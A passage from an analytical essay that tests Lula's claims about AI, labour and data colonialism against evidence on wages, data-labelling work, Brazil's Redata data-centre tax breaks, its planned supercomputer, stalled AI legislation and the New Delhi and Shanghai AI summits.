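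Better evidence on AI itself comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers saved about 3% of their time on average by using chatbots. The researchers found no significant effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects larger than about 2%. They estimated that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher pay.

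If a worker who earns $1,000 a week produces 3% more, worth about $30, pay would rise by $1 or $2 at the Danish rate. That would support Lula's argument if shareholders kept the rest, but some of it may go to customers through lower prices, and some may never become extra output because the worker has an easier day instead. Danish unions renegotiate pay only every few years, so the first two years of chatbots may be too early to judge their effect on pay.

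Among the firms that sell AI hardware, the gains go mainly to owners. Nvidia made $72.9 billion in profit in the year to January 2025 with about 36,000 employees, or about $2 million per employee. Its staff are very well paid, but shareholders received far more. Brazilians can buy Nvidia shares, but few have the savings to do so.

Lula's account of history is also partly right. In *Engels' Pause*, Allen (2009) found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages caught up later, which Allen attributes mainly to investment eventually growing fast enough to raise the demand for labour. That explanation leaves less credit for workers' struggle than Lula gives it, though unions and the vote may still have affected how quickly wages rose and how long people worked.

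In June 2026, Houngbo made much the same demand as Lula. According to TelQuel's *The UN calls for workers to benefit from the gains* (2026), he wanted AI's gains shared through better wages, stronger labour protections and more inclusive growth. Brazilian unions are in a weak position to win this. IBGE found that 8.9% of workers belonged to a union in 2024, down from 16.1% in 2012. Union agreements in Brazil also cover non-members in the same trade, but they do little for the nearly four in ten workers whose jobs are informal.

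### The people who label the data

AI developers pay large numbers of people to prepare and check their data. These workers draw boxes around pedestrians in photographs, transcribe speech, or judge which of two chatbot answers is better. Much of this work comes through online platforms that pay by the task and do not guarantee more work.

Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025), in *The Digital Labour of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*, collected questionnaires and interviews from 477 data workers in Brazil, 220 in Argentina and 214 in Venezuela. The work was precarious and badly paid, and many did it because they were short of money. They were also well educated, so they were qualified for other work. The sample wasn't random, because no full list of data workers exists, and it can't be used to estimate how many there are in Brazil.

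An earlier study found that Brazilians got worse terms than Americans on the same platform. Moreschi, Pereira and Cozman (2020), in *The Brazilian Workers in Amazon Mechanical Turk*, surveyed 149 Brazilians who did small tasks on Amazon's marketplace for online work. Amazon paid them in gift cards for its American shop, while workers in the United States could be paid into their bank accounts. To pay rent, a Brazilian had to sell the credit, usually at a discount.

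The best-known figures on pay are global and rather old. For the ILO's *Digital Labour Platforms and the Future of Work*, Berg and colleagues (2018) surveyed 3,500 workers in 75 countries. For every paid hour, they spent about 20 minutes on unpaid work such as looking for tasks. With that time included, half of the workers earned less than $2.16 an hour in 2017.

This was far below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25, but above Brazil's, which was about $1.33 an hour for a full-time worker that year. Brazilians may have earned less than the global median, but these comparisons help explain why educated Brazilians accept such work and why a company would look for them. Whether the work is exploitative depends partly on whether one compares the pay with other jobs in Brazil or with what the labels are worth to the developer.

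Some data work pays better. As models improve, developers need fewer people to label pedestrians in images and more doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and mark difficult problems. Mercor, an American firm that recruits such experts, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. A Brazilian doctor with good English could apply, but a developer that wants expertise in American law or finance will mostly hire Americans. The simple tasks that Brazilians have been doing are also among the easiest to automate.

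## Brazil's own record as a test of the argument

Brazil depends on foreign technology much as Lula says, but Brazilian governments, including his own, signed many of the contracts that created this dependence. He has announced serious measures to reduce it, but few are running yet. One of the most expensive, a tax break for data centres, mostly helps foreign companies.

### The theory of data colonialism

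Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias gave the colonialism charge its best-known academic form in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). They argue that technology companies treat everyday life as a raw material that is free for the taking, as European empires treated land and metals. In both cases, they say, someone seizes a resource, sets up unequal relations to keep it flowing, sends most of the benefit to a few places, and tells a story that makes this seem natural. The story used to be about civilising people and is now about connecting them. They compare a website's terms of service to the Requerimiento, a demand for submission that Spanish conquerors read out in Spanish to people who didn't know the language.

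The theory doesn't fully fit Lula's argument. Couldry and Mejias think companies take data from people in Ohio as well as in Bahia, and they treat China as a second centre of power beside the United States. If they are right, the main divide is between companies and users everywhere, and Brazil can't escape it by switching to Chinese suppliers.

Defenders of the companies reply that users benefit a lot in return. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) found that the median American Facebook user wanted about $48 to give it up for a month, several times what Facebook earned from each American. Couldry and Mejias could answer that people with no other way to reach their friends have no bargaining power.

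Others object that data has little value before someone processes it. The same is true of iron ore, and Lula's complaint is that the profitable processing happens elsewhere. Data does differ from ore in that many people can use it at once, as Hal Varian stressed when he was Google's chief economist. Unlike the silver Spain shipped away from Potosí, text that an American company has copied is still available for Brazil to train a model on, but Brazil lacks the chips and the engineers.

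The objection about violence is harder to answer. Slave ships brought nearly five million Africans to Brazil, and Google does nothing like that to its users. Couldry and Mejias accept the difference and say they are comparing what the two systems do, not how brutal they are, but the word "colonialism" gets much of its force from the brutality.

Dependency theory, an older and more modest Latin American theory, fits Brazil better. Its proponents argued in the 1960s that countries that export raw materials and import finished goods stay weak even if nobody conquers them. One proponent was Fernando Henrique Cardoso, later Lula's predecessor as president. He thought foreign investment could make a dependent country grow without making it independent. Critics of Lula's data centre policy now make a similar argument.

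### What leaves Brazil

*RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (Vilela, 2026) reports that, according to science minister Luciana Santos, 60% of Brazil's data processing happens abroad. The figure doesn't show who profits. A Brazilian shop, for example, may keep its records in Virginia simply because servers are cheaper there.

Lula had asked scientists for a "genuinely Guarani" AI, referring to one of Brazil's indigenous peoples. Sérgio Amadeu da Silveira (2024), a professor at the Federal University of ABC, near São Paulo, praised the idea but pointed out that Lula's government was handing public data to American companies. His example was SouGov, a service for federal employees. Under its terms of use, SouGov stored employees' chat messages in the United States so that IBM's Watson system could learn from them. The practice began under the previous president,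 Jair Bolsonaro, and was continuing in March 2024.

Civil servants' questions about payslips and holidays are probably worth little to IBM, so this is weak evidence that Brazil is giving away something valuable. It is better evidence that the Brazilian government is responsible for the arrangement, since IBM did not take the data by stealth and the government could have refused the terms.

Silveira also says that over 70% of Brazilian universities have handed their e-mail and file storage to Google and Microsoft. Storing a professor's e-mail is different from training a model on it, but the universities became dependent on these companies. Google had offered them unlimited free storage, but in 2022 it limited each institution to 100 terabytes. Universities that had closed their own servers then had to delete files, pay for more storage, or move files elsewhere.

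Brazil's public sector also sends money to foreign technology firms. Dias (2026), in *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, cites a 2025 study that found it spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. That is just over R$1 billion, about what the government plans to pay for its new AI supercomputer, but it is less than $60 million a year in a country of more than 200 million people. The total alone doesn't show whether Brazil overpaid, since a state-run replacement might have cost more.

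Minerals are so far the weakest part of Lula's complaint, because he is mostly warning about a trade that has barely begun. The US Geological Survey put Brazil's reserves of rare earths, a group of metals used mainly in magnets, at 21 million tonnes, second only to China's, but put Brazil's 2024 production at about 20 tonnes. Output has probably grown since then.

### What the government has built

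The national AI plan dates from July 2024. About 60% of its R$23 billion is for innovation in businesses, much of it as loans, and about a quarter is for infrastructure and research.

Brazil already has a government cloud, which the state-owned companies Serpro and Dataprev run in their own data centres. The buildings and staff are Brazilian, but much of the technology comes from foreign suppliers such as Amazon, Google and Oracle. Brazil therefore controls the data day to day, but the government still needs the suppliers for updates, support and licences.

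On 20 August 2026 Vilela reported four further projects, none of them finished.

| Project | Who supplies the technology | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer in Macaíba, near Natal | Whoever wins the tender | Site chosen |
| Computing centre in Rio de Janeiro, with AI models in Portuguese | Huawei and iFlytek, both Chinese | Due to start in July 2027 |
| Chips based on RISC-V, an open standard | Instituto Eldorado in Campinas, with partners in Barcelona | 10 to 15 years of development ahead |
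| Brazilian alternative to foreign cloud providers | Not decided | Agreement to design it signed |

The government opened the tender for the supercomputer in September. El Destape's *Brasil lanza una licitación millonaria para construir una de las diez supercomputadoras* (2026) quotes Lula as saying that neither the Chinese nor the Americans are better than Brazilians. The planned machine would reach 7,200 petaflops, compared with 27 for Brazil's most powerful computer today, and Santos expects it to be among the ten most powerful in the world.

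That ranking is doubtful. The world's fastest machine in 2025 reached about 1,800 petaflops in the high-precision arithmetic that scientific rankings use, so the Brazilian figure must refer to the lower-precision arithmetic used for AI. The machine would then equal roughly 3,600 to 7,200 Nvidia H100 chips, depending on the precision. Elon Musk's xAI had about 200,000 chips at one site in 2025.

The Brazilian machine could still be very useful. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. The Brazilian machine could do that much work in two to five weeks if nobody else were using it. Brazil could therefore train a respectable model in Portuguese, though one well behind the current leaders. Companies, universities and government bodies would also be waiting to use the machine.

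RISC-V is a set of basic instructions that anyone may build a chip around without paying for a licence. Using it would free Brazilian designers from depending on the owners of closed designs, but they would still need a factory to make their chips, and the most advanced factories are mainly in Taiwan.

In Rio, the government will spend R$1.276 billion over five years on a project that includes a "sovereign" set of software. The project would make Brazil less dependent on American companies, but its partners are Huawei and another Chinese company, both under American export restrictions since 2019. Whether Brazil becomes more independent depends on whether its engineers learn to run and repair the system without Huawei.

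### Tax breaks for data centres

Lula signed the data centre law, known as Redata, on 15 September 2026. It replaced a temporary measure from 2025 that had lapsed because Congress never voted on it. The Câmara dos Deputados' *Nova lei cria incentivo fiscal para instalação de datacenters no Brasil* sets out the terms. Companies pay no federal taxes on data centre equipment, whether bought in Brazil or imported. They must use renewable or low-emission electricity and invest 2% of the equipment's value in Brazil. They must also either reserve 10% of their capacity for Brazilian customers, public bodies or research institutions, or spend a further 10% of the equipment's value on research.

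A company that installs R$10 billion of equipment in São Paulo would therefore have to invest R$200 million, or 2%, and could sell 90% of the capacity abroad. In the poorer North, Northeast and Centre-West, the investment requirement falls to 1.6% and the share of capacity reserved for Brazil falls to 8%.

The 2026 budget allows for a R$5.2 billion revenue loss from Redata, nearly as much as the average annual budget of the whole AI plan, according to Said (2026), in *Senado aprova PLP sobre exceções a restrições fiscais com Redata*. Startupi's *Redata* (2026) puts the total for the first few years above R$7 billion. The actual loss this year should be much smaller, since the law came into force in mid-September. Some of the "lost" tax is also on equipment that nobody would have imported at the full rate.

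In *At UNGA, Lula Defends Democracy and Brazil’s Efforts to Regulate Tech* (2025), the Brazilian journalist Laís Martins criticised the 2025 version, which had the same 10% and 2% conditions. She argued that Lula spoke loudly of sovereignty at the UN while his plan gave up tax revenue and natural resources without ensuring that Brazil became less dependent on foreign technology. The firms that could benefit were all foreign, she wrote, so big tech would still process Brazil's data after the data moved to Brazil. Three Brazilian civil society groups, Idec, IP.rec and Lapin, called the policy a serious inconsistency and warned about water, electricity prices and the rights of local communities. In Ceará, an indigenous group was going to court over a $10 billion data centre planned for TikTok, saying that nobody had consulted it.

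Silveira told Martins that technology companies encourage people to confuse sovereignty with the location of data. An American company can run a data centre in Ceará from California. Under the Cloud Act of 2018, American courts can also order it to hand over data it stores abroad. Brazil claims a similar power, since its Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that Brazilian authorities may demand data directly from foreign providers. But the United States can enforce its orders much more easily, because the companies are headquartered there.

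The risk of losing a service is also real. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice overseeing Bolsonaro's trial. The sanctions barred American companies from doing business with him, and a data centre in Brazil would not have protected his access to their services. The Treasury lifted the sanctions that December.

The government replies that its policies are a necessary first step. Fernando Haddad, then finance minister, called data sovereignty an urgent problem, and the government argued that data goes abroad because processing it in Brazil costs too much. The government also attaches conditions to foreign investment to build Brazilian skills. For instance, the supercomputer's supplier must transfer technology and use some Brazilian suppliers, and the government expects the project to train 5,000 people in five years.

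Inter-American Dialogue's *AI in the Global South* reports that Beatriz Vasconcellos, an official in Lula's office, divides AI sovereignty into control over data, operations, technology and governance. Redata adds a little to Brazil's control over operations and governance, since Brazilian staff would run the data centers and Brazilian courts could exercise jurisdiction over them, but it adds very little to control over technology. The supercomputer's conditions are better designed to increase control over technology, but the government is giving up several times more revenue for Redata than it is spending on the supercomputer.

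### Would more sovereignty cost too much?

Critics from the other side think Brazil should worry less about independence and more about price. Cory and Dascoli (2021), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank that technology companies help fund, estimated that restrictions on moving data abroad reduce trade and productivity and raise prices. Brazil has mostly avoided such restrictions. Redata makes foreign equipment cheaper, so this criticism hardly applies to it.

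Brazil's own history is a warning about protecting a domestic technology industry. From the late 1970s until the early 1990s, it kept foreign companies out of its market for small computers. Luzio and Greenstein (1995), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, found that Brazilian machines improved quickly but never caught up with foreign ones on price and performance. The Reagan administration opened a trade investigation in 1985 and threatened tariffs two years later, after Brazil refused to allow sales of Microsoft's operating system. The policy trained a generation of engineers but left businesses with worse computers for years.

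American retaliation is a current problem too. In July 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods, citing Bolsonaro's trial and Brazil's treatment of American technology companies among his reasons. Martins reports that the data centre incentives were apparently part of the tariff talks that followed, after lobbying by American firms. If so, Lula could offer Washington a policy that he presented as a way to gain independence.

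### The bills in Congress

Brazil's main AI bill, which the Senate passed in December 2024, would create rights for people affected by AI systems and duties for the companies behind them. The Senate's version would also make developers pay for copyrighted work they use in training, which is the nearest Brazil has come to a legal "fair return" for data. The payments would go to writers and newspapers, but not to the millions of people whose posts and messages are also useful for training.

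The bill then stalled in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said he would put it to a vote only after reaching an agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. A month later Congress put off the vote until after the elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reports. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Chamber does not appear to have voted on it by early December.

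A bill on competition in digital markets, written by Lula's government, has moved faster. The Chamber passed it on 3 December 2026 and sent it to the Senate. According to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara aprova projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais*, a new department of the competition authority, Cade, would investigate companies with yearly revenue above R$50 billion worldwide or R$5 billion in Brazil. Cade's tribunal could then place special obligations on those that control access to a digital market. Practically all big tech companies meet the revenue threshold. This measure best matches Lula's complaint about concentration because it deals with market power directly.

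Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro drafted the Chamber's version of Redata and is also responsible for its report on the AI bill. Prado (2026), in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs*, reported a week before the vote that Ribeiro was working to weaken the competition bill and had visited technology companies at public expense. Lula does not control Congress, so blaming him for every delay would be unfair, but Redata became law within the year while the AI bill did not.

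### New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Lula called concentrated control of algorithms "domination" and asked for governance through the UN. The summit's final text, the New Delhi Declaration, did not mention "multilateralism" or the UN. Dias reports that it called for "multistakeholder engagement" instead, and that Lula signed it reluctantly.

India's government wanted something else from the summit. Rafael Zanatta, a director of the research and advocacy group Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, had spent a year on industrial policy for minerals, chips, data centres and training, much of it in line with American wishes. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact on AI supply chains, while Brazil took no part in the talks on it.

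The United States is probably the other half of the explanation. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, said in New Delhi that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. A host who wanted an American signature had good reason to leave the UN out. Seven months earlier, after all, India had signed the Rio BRICS declaration, which asked the UN to take the lead.

India also had less reason to worry about foreign companies. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit* notes that the Indian group Reliance and its telecoms company Jio promised $109.8 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and the Adani Group $100 billion for data centres by 2035. Brazil has no private investor on that scale. Data Privacy Brasil thinks Lula's emphasis on rights and Modi's on industry are compatible, since companies also benefit from predictable law.

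James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist whom Dias quotes, was more pessimistic. He thought the declaration opened the way for big tech and the major states to settle the rules between themselves, leaving the Global South to buy products and supply data. The declaration is not binding, so it cannot do much by itself, but it shows how little support Lula's main demand had at a summit in the Global South.

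After his speech, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to discuss attracting data centres. They promised to "deepen the partnership" and posed for a photograph. Dias sets this meeting beside the speech, and the contrast is awkward. A president can reasonably bargain with a company he wants to regulate, but in the public account Lula was asking Google for more investment, and nothing suggests that he asked for better terms.

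Lula got more from India itself. The two governments signed agreements on critical minerals and on digital cooperation, including exchanges about large language models, and set a target of $20 billion in trade over five years. He said he wanted to strengthen the Global South so that the world would not return to a cold war between two powers.

### Shanghai

Five months later Brazil signed the founding document of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that China proposed in 2025. According to Vilela, the organization aims to develop global governance through open-source models that any company can use.

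Lula had said in New Delhi that no such forum could replace the UN. Joining one doesn't contradict that, and the UN had planned its own meeting for the same month, the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. But the Dialogue is a place for discussion, while China has models and equipment to offer, which probably explains the decision to join better than any theory of governance does.

Membership gives Brazil another source of technology and something to mention when it negotiates with American companies. It also makes Lula's claim to stand between two powers less credible, since Brazil is now in the Chinese-led organisation but not the American-led pact. If the founding document is a treaty, Brazil's Congress must approve it before it binds the country.
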